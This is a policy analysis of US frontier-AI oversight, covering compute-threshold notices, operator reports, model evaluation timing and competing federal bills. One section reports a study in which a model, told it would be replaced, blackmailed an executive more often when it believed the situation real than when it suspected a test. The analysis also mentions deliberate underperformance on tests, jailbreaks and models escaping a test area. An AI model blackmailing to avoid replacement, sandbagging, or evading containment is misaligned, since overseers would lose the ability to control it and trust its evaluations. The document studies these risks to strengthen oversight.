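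Timing is a strong reason not to. Suppose a developer with a 50 MW site files a notice on 15 April and decides the next day to start a run of 10^26 operations immediately. It would not have to report the run until 15 July, and even if BIS sent questions that day, the answers would not be due until mid-August. The run would finish on 19 July with H100s, or on 4 June with GB200s, almost six weeks before the developer had to report it. Under a yearly schedule, the government would learn of the GB200 run ten months after it ended.

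Several groups therefore asked BIS for extra reports between the quarterly ones. MIRI suggested that a company that unexpectedly decides on a run above the threshold should notify BIS within about one business week. It said this would also remove an incentive to start risky runs just after a report. It wanted BIS to adjust the interval between regular reports to the typical length of a large training run. IAPS similarly requested reports on sudden breakthroughs in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute's comment, proposed a one-week deadline for companies to report unexpected dangerous abilities.

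A one-week deadline was reasonable in 2024, but the largest site in 2026 could perform 10^26 operations in about two days, so the notice could arrive after the run had finished. A better rule would require the developer to give notice before the run starts, however late it decides to train, but not to wait for permission. The notice could be a few lines long.

If a short notice provides the early warning, the detailed report can be less frequent, which addresses much of the industry's complaint. CCIA also asked that companies with nothing new to report be allowed to confirm that a model or cluster was still operating instead of describing it again. BIS promised something like this in its explanation of the rule, but the rule's text was unclear enough that the Chamber asked whether companies had to report the same cluster every quarter.

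### How much to ask

Research groups mostly wanted more questions, while industry groups wanted fewer. MIRI's list for developers included new training methods, unpublished efficiency gains, the use of AI to speed up their own research, internal forecasts of future abilities, and recent departures of employees with access to sensitive information. Chaudhry wanted the raw data from red-team tests, including results that testers had set aside as anomalies, and an anonymised profile of each tester showing their expertise and any conflicts of interest.

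Chaudhry argues for reporting raw data because averages can hide the most important results. In one illustration, 100 biologists test a model, and it makes them 10% better on average at planning a biological weapon. Ten of them might have improved by 20% while another ten didn't improve at all. A government worried about a single attack needs to know about the ten who improved by 20%.

SIIA feared that so much information would overwhelm BIS and make the reports less valuable. This concern is fair, because raw records from hundreds of tests at up to 15 companies could easily exceed what a small office could read, and the office may then miss warnings in them. Chaudhry suggested that companies that cannot share raw data report the range and distribution of results instead. That would be a better default for all companies, with the raw data available on request.

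The same approach can be used to sort MIRI's list. An agency should ask regularly about gains in training efficiency, because they determine how long a threshold of 10^26 FLOP remains useful, and McCandlish's disclosure about Claude suggests that outsiders had misjudged them. It could wait until after an incident to ask for details of departing staff, which are personal information it would rarely need otherwise.

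In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, supported the rule overall but asked BIS to make the questions more specific. It wanted the binding text to name four hazards that appeared only in the rule's explanation: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. METR also pointed out a drafting mistake. The proposed text would have required companies to report what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests", but a higher score on a test of help with weapons means a more dangerous model.

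Both Chaudhry and IAPS wanted a channel for employees to report directly to BIS. Employees are likely to notice a worrying ability in a model first, and may disagree with how their company describes it. The channel would add little paperwork and give the agency a source that doesn't depend on the company's account.

### Leaks

The proposed rule would have required companies to send their notices to a single BIS email address. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the notices and the companies' answers to BIS's questions would have learned which companies were training the largest models, who held the weights and how the weights were protected.

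METR recommended end-to-end encryption, strict access controls and written rules on whom BIS could share the information with. SIIA thought email was entirely unsuitable. Companies often encrypt an attachment and send the password in a second message, but this doesn't protect the file if an intruder can read the whole inbox. SIIA suggested using a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers, and storing the files in an isolated system.

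Legal protections for confidentiality were already fairly strong. The statute behind the rule forbids BIS from publishing the information it collects unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber also wanted an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. An explicit exemption is easy to write and would reassure companies, but it would not prevent theft.

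MIRI proposed three levels of confidentiality. The highest would cover algorithmic secrets, the location of model weights and cybersecurity details. The middle level would cover information, such as test results, meant for particular agencies or trusted partners. The lowest would cover general information that would do little harm if published. MIRI also warned against using the sensitivity of the data as an excuse for collecting too little.

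The surest way to protect the most sensitive details is to leave them at the site. An agency can ask which security standard the site meets and when someone last inspected it, and send an official to read the full security plan on the premises. Anyone who broke into the agency's files would then find the standard and the inspection date, but not the plan.

### Records that operators keep on their customers

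The State of California's vetoed SB 1047 took this approach to the customers of large clusters. The bill required operators to keep records and hand them to the state's attorney general on request, with no regular reports. The duties applied when a customer used enough computing resources to train a model covered by the bill. The operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and means of payment
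- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check both again before each use if the customer came back for similar amounts of computing
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times
- store records of these steps for seven years
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

Banks call such checks know-your-customer rules. The payment details would help an investigator find a developer that had split a training run among several accounts, since the accounts might share a bank or card even if the names differed.

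However, SB 1047's trigger was poorly defined because it did not specify the period over which a customer's resources had to be "sufficient to train a covered model". A thousand H100s would be sufficient after eight years. A clearer trigger would be 7 million H100-hours in any 90 days, or about 3,200 chips running continuously. At 40% utilisation, this is about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute threshold, which is low enough to reveal a customer spreading a run over several operators.

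The bill's cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would also have exempted a 50 MW site full of H100s. Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 might have been a better threshold, because a cluster running at that speed needs about a quarter of a year to reach 10^26 operations. A 50 MW site with H100s runs at close to that speed, 1.2 × 10^19 operations per second at 40% utilisation, so a rule requiring customer checks at all sites above 50 MW would roughly follow Chaudhry's suggestion.

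The federal Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, to keep hackers from renting American computers under false names. Chaudhry wanted similar checks on American customers who use large amounts of computing, and wanted chip-makers to report large sales. MIRI would have operators report data even on some customers below the reporting threshold, in case those customers were trying to avoid being reported.

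Checks on domestic customers raise a privacy concern. SB 1047 partly addressed this by letting operators accept a company's contact details in place of an individual's. A high trigger addresses most of the rest, because a customer that rents thousands of chips for three months is almost certainly a company or a large research institution. At $2 per chip-hour, it will have spent $14 million.

### Energy and water reports

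Under Senator Warner's July 2026 package, *A Framework for America's AI Future*, data centres would report their energy and water use to the states where they operate. The states would pass the reports to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish a compilation every year. Operators of planned sites would submit estimates at least 180 days before opening.

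The figures are meant to inform local communities, but they have some value for AI oversight. A site that used 350,000 megawatt-hours in a year drew an average of 40 MW. If its operator had told the AI agency that most of the chips were idle, the two reports would be hard to reconcile. An annual energy total arrives too late to warn of a training run.

An operator above both thresholds should not have to estimate its power twice. The AI agency could accept a copy of the 180-day estimate and ask only for what the estimate leaves out, such as the type and number of chips. Since the estimate would go to a state first, a federal rule would need to require the operator to send the agency a copy on the same day.

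### What developers already report

Three states have passed laws that impose reporting duties on developers. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's law and the Illinois law that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

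A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Developers also publish a report on each new model when they release it. A state would not learn from either document that a large training run is about to start.

Incident reports are due only after something has gone wrong. California gives companies 15 days to report to its Office of Emergency Services, according to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*. New York allows 72 hours, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois also allows 72 hours, but only 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the definitions of an incident mostly require actual harm, a company may have nothing to report for years.

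Two provisions in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* come closer to early warning. The first requires a developer to report a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. SB 53 has the same requirement. This reporting matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and the public would not otherwise know the model existed.

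The second is a disclosure statement that a large developer must file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. It lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the company renews it every year. It doesn't cover chips, sites or training plans.

The Illinois law handles confidentiality well. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and only officials with a specific need may see the summaries. The state publishes the list of developers that have filed but withholds their contact details. From 2029 it will also publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. A developer can instead satisfy the Illinois duties by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Such a standard must include independent audits as well as incident reports,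 so a federal rule that required only notices would not qualify.

The EU's AI Act has the only notification duty now in force that is tied directly to a compute threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well in advance, so the two weeks will often begin before training does. The notice must contain enough information to show that the model meets the threshold. A developer that sells its models in Europe could send a US agency much the same document, adding the planned start date and the clusters it intends to use.

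### How a company divides its compute

Dean and Larsen's more ambitious proposal, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), is for AI companies to publish, perhaps every two weeks, how they divide their computing power between making models more capable and everything else. Governments or the companies themselves could then slow AI development by limiting the share used for making models more capable, without switching any chips off.

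Each company would begin by logging every job on its chips, with the time used, the type of chip and who started the job. It would convert these times into a common unit such as H100-hours. Finally, it would sort the jobs into categories and add them up. One of their illustrations looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
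| Serving customers, where the output is also used for training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

In one example of a company that has agreed to slow down, capabilities work falls from 66% to 20% (counting the customer data used for training), and serving customers rises to 51%.

Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. To discourage companies from hiding capabilities work in the non-capabilities category, each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from that category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. They also warn that executives could lie, or that staff could meet the target on paper by moving work to outside computers.

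Public disclosure every two weeks makes sense for a slowdown in which rivals need to reassure one another, but it reveals more than early warning requires, since competitors could see when a company had begun a major training run. A government could get most of the early-warning benefit from a confidential quarterly figure.

The proposal also requires information that an operator doesn't have. An operator can usually distinguish training from inference, but it can't tell whether a customer's training run is meant to improve capabilities or safety. The operator's report should therefore divide the site's computing into training, inference, other work and idle time, and leave finer distinctions to the developer. Dean and Larsen's log also records whether the results of each inference job feed into training. Developers should keep this entry, because it identifies the practice attempts that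 a good counting rule for reinforcement learning would include.

The report has to give chip-hours, because percentages alone would be almost useless to a regulator. A 50 MW site with 31,000 H100s has 67 million H100-hours available in 90 days. If 64% of them go to training at 40% utilisation, the site performs about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below the 10^26 threshold. At a site twenty times larger, the same 64% is 1.2 × 10^27 operations, twelve times the threshold.

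Training totals have a similar problem because counting rules differ so much. CCIA and SIIA both asked BIS to adopt the counting method of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that companies' figures would be comparable. Any single method would be better than none, but having developers report pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately would be better still, because BIS could then apply a new counting rule to old reports.

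### A specimen report for a 50 MW operator

The report below is for an imaginary site with 31,000 H100s that rents computing to AI developers. BIS is assumed to receive it. Anyone may see "public" entries. BIS may pass "shared" entries to agencies named in the rule, such as the Department of Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. "Withheld" entries stay with a few BIS officials or in the operator's own files.

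| Field | Specimen entry | Purpose | When due | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Operator, site owner and the parent of each | Identifies who is responsible and which sites to combine | At registration; changes within 30 days | Public |
| Contacts | Three people, one always on call | Lets officials ask urgent questions | As above | Withheld |
| Location | Town and county; plan of the buildings | Shows whether neighbouring buildings form one site | At registration | Town and county public; plan withheld |
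| Facility power | 50 MW from all sources | Determines whether the rule applies | On signing a grid connection agreement or starting construction; again before expansion | Public |
| IT power | 40 MW | Allows a rough check on the number of chips | 180 days before opening; again before expansion | Shared |
| AI chips | 31,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 3.1 × 10^19 operations per second (16-bit) | Shows how quickly the site could complete a large run | Planned number 180 days before opening; actual number every quarter | Shared |
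| Network | 400 Gbit/s between machines; 100 Gbit/s to a second site | Shows whether the chips can train one model, alone or with another site | Before opening; again on any change | Shared |
| Use in the past quarter | 40 million H100-hours for training, 20 million for inference, 7 million idle | Allows an estimate of the operations performed | Every quarter | Shared |
| Large customers | Names of two customers above 7 million H100-hours | Helps to find runs divided among operators | Every quarter | Shared |
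| Customer records | Nothing filed; the operator keeps payment and access records for seven years | Helps to trace a customer that gave a false identity | On request | Withheld |
| Large bookings | Customer A: 25,000 chips for 130 days from 1 March | Gives early warning and a check on the developer's notice | Within a week of the booking and always before the start | Withheld |
| Hardware sold or removed | 2,000 older chips, with the buyer's name | Shows where computing capacity has gone | Every quarter | Shared |
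| Security | Standard met and date of last inspection | Shows how well the site protects customers' models from theft | Every year | Withheld |
| Emergency shutdown | Who can cut the power, and how long it takes | Shows whether the site could stop a dangerous system | Every year | Withheld |
| Incidents | None | Alerts officials to stolen chips or intruders | Within 72 hours | Shared |
| Energy and water | 350,000 megawatt-hours; water use in litres | Informs the public and gives a check on reported use | Every year | Public |

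Most of the entries come from MIRI's list for clusters, SB 1047's customer records or Warner's environmental reports. The shutdown entry may be useful even for an ordinary data centre. MIRI cites a fire at a French site where it took three hours to turn off the electricity because there was no universal cut-off.

The operator does not have to report customers' code, training data or model designs, because the developer can answer questions about its own model. The operator also doesn't have to judge whether a customer's run will exceed 10^26 operations, because BIS calculates that from the booking the operator reports.

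A site used only for inference would file the entries down to the network and a statement of its main use once, then update them if anything changed. It would still report incidents, customers above the 7-million-hour level and any large booking for training. The site would also report its energy and water use if Warner's bill became law.

Operators need the quarterly figures for their own billing and accounts anyway, so reporting them should take much less time than answering BIS's questionnaire. The figures are also easy to interpret together. In the specimen, 40 million H100-hours of training come to about 5.7 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation, so no single run could have passed the compute threshold at this site during the quarter unless utilisation was unusually high or the chips ran in 8-bit. Customer A's booking could pass it, because 25,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 1.1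 × 10^26 operations in 130 days. If Customer A has not filed a notice, BIS can ask it why before 1 March.

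## What would have to be evaluated, when and by whom

An operator's report can show that a customer has booked enough chips for a very large training run, but not what the resulting model will be able to do. The same 31,000 chips could train a weather model in one quarter and a model skilled at hacking in the next. Testers therefore can't evaluate a 50 MW site for dangerous capabilities, only the models trained there.

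### What the operator of a 50 MW site can do

Crossing 50 MW can reasonably trigger a security check of the site. An inspector would want to know who can reach the machines, how the operator would notice someone copying a model's weights, and how quickly staff could cut the power.

The inspector should also check that any area used for testing models is properly isolated. The models in the Hugging Face incident had escaped from such an area. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking to add containment rules to that act, a House bill on frontier AI. An inspector can do part of this check before any dangerous model exists, by running an ordinary program in the test area and trying to reach the internet from it.

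The operator can also help ensure that testing takes place. Before a customer began a booking large enough for 10^26 operations, the operator would ask for a copy of the developer's notice to BIS and the name of whoever would test the model. If the customer had neither, the operator would tell BIS. The operator would not have to understand the tests or see the results, which are the developer's responsibility.

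### How an evaluation works

Testers begin by choosing the harms to look for. Most of the federal bills concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, gives the most detailed definition. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have contributed in one of these ways:

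- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The phrase "not publicly available" affects test design. A model that only repeats public information adds little danger, so a good test compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet.

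Next, the testers try to draw out the model's full ability. They use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, give it suitable software tools, and let it reason at length and try many times. If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Even if all 100 attempts fail, the true success rate per attempt could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

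These attempts need little computation. For a model with 500 billion active parameters, 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each take about 10^22 operations, one ten-thousandth of the compute threshold. Testing is slow mainly because experts have to write realistic tasks, repair the tools and grade the answers.

The testers then try to get past the safeguards on the version customers will use, such as refusals, filters and monitoring for misuse. They use jailbreaks, which are prompts or other tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, this step is of little use, because anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away. In that case, the decision should rest on what the model can do without safeguards.

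Finally, someone compares the results with a limit and decides what happens to the model. The developer may release it, restrict it to vetted customers, strengthen the safeguards and test again, or keep it off the market. The limit has to be set before the results are known, because a company that has just spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model will be tempted to judge its results acceptable.

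The original FRONTIER Act treats the developer's precautions as adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with large enough benefits could therefore pass despite a very high risk, and the assessor would have to estimate a new model's economic value as well as its dangers. A limit on how much the model improves a novice's chance of success would be easier to apply, though the exact number would be a matter of judgement.

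### A weapons test with numbers

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a public report on the model, describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and another could also use Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a detailed list of requirements.

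The internet group averaged 25% and the group with Claude averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for its stricter protections, so it released the model with them in place.

Each group had only about eight to ten people, and each average had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. Within those margins, the improvement could have been anywhere from 1.3 times (50% against 38%) to 6.3 times (76% against 12%). A regulator with a limit of twofold or fivefold improvement could not have said with confidence whether the model exceeded it. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, but the obvious ways to make such a trial more useful are still larger groups and practical tasks, both of which take time.

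### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) put models in charge of email at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

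The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gap, but an eightfold difference is hard to dismiss. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real conversations, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Models have become more capable since then, and they are unlikely to have become worse at this.

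Tests of what a model chooses to do are the most vulnerable to deception by the model, while tests of what it can do are more robust because it cannot fake an ability it lacks. It could still deliberately perform badly, but testers can make that harder by building tasks from real work and training the model on similar tasks before measuring it. They can also check results against records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group in Washington, wants evaluation to continue after release, which would provide such records for every model on the market.

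### Before training, during it and after it

Before training starts, there is no model to test, but an agency can ask for the developer's test plan and limits, check the site's security, and look at results from smaller models trained in the same way. These checks are enough to identify a developer that has made no preparations.

During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, so that they can restart if something breaks. Testing a checkpoint can reveal a dangerous ability weeks or months before the run ends, in time to tighten security or stop training. But an unfinished model often performs far below its potential because it lacks the gains from post-training. Testers would have to fine-tune the checkpoint briefly first, and even then, finding no dangerous abilities would not show that the final model is safe.

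The next opportunity to evaluate the model comes after training is complete and before the company's own staff start using it. A model can do harm before customers see it, as the Hugging Face incident showed, but this stage is easy to overlook because laws usually regulate products.

A test just before release is the most complete because the safeguards are in place by then. It is also the last chance to prevent harm to the public, but it comes too late to prevent the model from being stolen or escaping during internal use. The most thorough test of the model's abilities should therefore take place before internal use, and the safeguards should be tested before release. Tests at checkpoints during training can be shorter and mostly automated.

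### A worked timeline

Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations on a cluster with 100 MW of facility power. If the cluster uses H100s, the earlier assumptions give about 62,500 chips and a run of 141 days. The developer uses four-fifths of the operations for pre-training and the rest for reinforcement learning. The table assumes three weeks for each of the main tests, a figure that does not come from any of the bills.

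| Day | Operations so far | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | None | The developer files its notice, test plan and limits. An inspector checks the site. |
| 0 | None | Training starts. |
| 47 | 1 × 10^26 | The developer tests a checkpoint while training continues. |
| 112 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Pre-training ends. The developer tests another checkpoint and starts reinforcement learning. |
| 141 | 3 × 10^26 | Training ends. Outside testers measure the model's full ability. |
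| 162 | 3 × 10^26 | If the results are within the limits, staff may use the model. Testers start on the safeguards. |
| 183 | 3 × 10^26 | The developer or the government decides on release. |

With GB200s, the same site would cross 10^26 FLOP on day 25 and finish training on day 74, and the decision on release would come on day 116. The six weeks of testing would take up 36% of the schedule, up from 23%. As chips improve, developers will therefore have more reason to complain about the time tests take.

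Faster chips also leave less time to act on a checkpoint test. If the test on day 47 takes a week, the H100 cluster performs another 1.5 × 10^25 operations before the results arrive, and the GB200 cluster performs nearly twice as many. A developer that wants to be able to stop in time has to pause the run while testing or test more often.

The original FRONTIER Act requires an outside assessor to report on the largest developers at least every six months, but the bill does not tie these reports to model releases. If the H100 run began the day after one report, the next would be due at about the time of release. If the run used GB200s instead, the model could have been on sale for more than two months by then.

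The bill partly makes up for this by requiring an assessor to file an extra report within seven days of concluding that new abilities have invalidated its last one, and by letting the Commerce Department order an assessment at any time. Both provisions depend on someone noticing the new model, so a notice before each large training run would make them considerably more useful.

### Developers, auditors and the government

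Developers can test soonest and most cheaply, because their staff know how to get the best performance from the model and can examine a checkpoint on the day they save it. But they also have the most to lose from a bad result, so serious proposals let them run tests and have someone else check their work.

The original FRONTIER Act separates two of the things an independent auditor can check. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass this audit. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework and precautions were good enough. The assessor would also have to consider the company's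 internal use of its models.

A developer with a single model above 10^26 FLOP might fall below both levels. When it released the model, it would have to publish a report that included the results of any risk assessments done under its framework, but no outsider would have to confirm those results. A rule meant to give the government an early look at every model above the threshold would have to require at least a short government test of such developers' models.

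Government testers can use classified information about weapons that private auditors generally cannot, and they do not depend on the developer for their income. They may also be more practical for now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a framework based on private assessors has to create that industry from scratch. With only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

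Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that a competitive market of private assessors who answer for real-world outcomes would work better. Competition might well produce better methods, but it could also help developers find the least demanding assessor unless the government keeps licensing standards high.

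A sensible division would have the government run the weapons tests, for which secrecy matters most, and have auditors do the slower work of examining a company's security, records and internal controls. Each could repeat a random sample of the developer's tests rather than all of them, and investigate further if the results differed.

### How the federal proposals make these choices

Congress has not yet enacted any of the bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote the oldest and were still pressing for a vote a year later (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the newest texts, which appeared within about two weeks of each other in November and December 2026.

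| Proposal | Models covered | Evaluator | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal (2025) | Above 10^26 operations | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Developers that do not take part may not deploy |
| Original FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Above 10^26; regular outside assessment for the largest companies only | Licensed private assessors | Temporary emergency orders |
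| Revised FRONTIER Act (November 2026) | Advanced AI | Independent assessors | Government may block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Frontier models | Government staff inside the companies | Commerce Secretary may block release |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced AI | Independent assessors | No release without approval |
| Anthropic's proposal (2026) | Above 10^25, from large companies | Registered assessors, whom developers may pay | Only for specified imminent risks |

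The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give government testers unusually wide access. It would require the Energy Department to start a programme within 90 days and let it demand a model's code, training data and weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* puts the bill's threshold at 10^26 operations. The testers would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks they expected criminals to use, and arrange "blind model evaluations" where feasible.

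But the bill's ban on deployment applies only to developers that refuse to take part or hand over information. A developer that cooperated could release a model that had terrible test results, because the department's duty is to write a report and recommend precautions. The bill also defines deployment as giving outsiders access, so a company could use an untested model internally. These limits make sense for a programme whose stated purpose is to collect evidence for later laws, but they mean the programme would not stop a dangerous model in the meantime.

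In his July package, Senator Warner similarly seeks government access to models before release. Access gives officials time to test and warn, and many developers would probably act on a serious warning. But if a developer disagreed with the result, officials would need further power to delay the release.

The original FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders that halt a model's development and internal use as well as its release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days and then a final one for 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer could not avoid it with minor fine-tuning.

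An emergency order requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. It is unclear whether a finished model on a secure server can pose such a risk. The developer could argue that nothing is imminent until customers have access, while the Secretary could reply that the announced release date makes the risk imminent. A drafter could settle this by stating that a planned release counts.

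Anthropic's draft bill sets a similar test with a shorter list of causes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a power to block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Assessors who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

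Safety advocates reacted badly. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. But both texts set the same thresholds for harm and require an assessor to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The original FRONTIER Act also makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's clearest advantages are its longer list of dangers, which includes chemical and nuclear weapons, and its requirement that assessors be licensed, whereas Anthropic's draft only requires them to register. Anthropic said within days that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety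 backlash*).

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, so any doubt or delay would keep the model off the market. The other bills would let a developer release a model unless the government acts. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies.

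Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November and a draft text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues judge it the strongest of the newest bills. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs would presumably include training compute, so the government could come to ration compute as well as use it to trigger reports.

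Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. In that time, the 100 MW cluster in the timeline could complete nearly four runs of 3 × 10^26 operations with H100s, or seven with GB200s. The original FRONTIER Act would also have taken about 18 months, because it allowed 180 days to write the licensing rules and gave the largest developers a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor.

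The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three newest bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so an assessor would have less to measure a model against. The SAFE AI Act's timing is the best available for learning about a model early, because the Act is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as requiring tests before internal use. A drafter could adopt that timing without adopting the Act's limits on the pace of development.

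### Voluntary arrangements in 2026

Until Congress acts, federal oversight depends on voluntary arrangements under Executive Order 14409 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, commitments that AI companies made on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

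The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start. Until then, auditors will have to work from each company's own policies, so the first audits will probably be hard to compare.

The arrangements are formally voluntary but may be less so in practice. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's system of approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Companies that depend on the government for contracts and export licences have good reasons to wait for its agreement. But an informal system gives developers no clear standard to meet. A new developer that has signed nothing may also not take part at all, whereas a legal duty at 10^26 FLOP would cover it.

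### The cost of delay

Developers can object that six weeks of testing is a long time when rivals release new models every few months. At $2 per chip-hour, the 62,500 H100s in the timeline cost $3 million a day, so leaving them idle for six weeks would cost $126 million, compared with about $420 million for the training run itself.

The developer could use its chips to start the next run or serve existing customers while testers examined the new model. The main cost of waiting would be lost sales, and the developer might also lose customers to competitors. If the same rule applied to every large developer, American firms would mostly stop losing customers to one another for this reason, but they could still lose them to foreign competitors outside the rule.

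Testers can reduce the delay by writing their tasks, setting up their tools and practising on checkpoints during the four months of training. Developers already run many of these tests, so the additional delay may be much less than six weeks. The rule should give the government a fixed period to finish, with one extension if it finds something serious. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless model indefinitely.

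### Whether the agency could do the work

With a deadline, an agency that cannot finish in time has to let models through before it has finished evaluating them. The Institute for Security and Technology argues more generally that a testing requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

The original FRONTIER Act was weak on implementation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill relies heavily on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but creates the position in a single line among the definitions. That official would have 180 days to issue all the required regulations and set up the reporting systems. The bill's fees on large developers would pay for running the register of companies, not for testing.

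An earlier draft of the bill, from June 2026, addressed this better. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* says it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, and let CAISI charge fees to developers and assessors and pay technical experts above the normal government scale. At an illustrative $500,000 a year for each expert, including equipment and support, $100 million would pay for 200 people. That is 40 for each of the five leading laboratories, or about 13 for each company if BIS's upper estimate of 15 companies is right.

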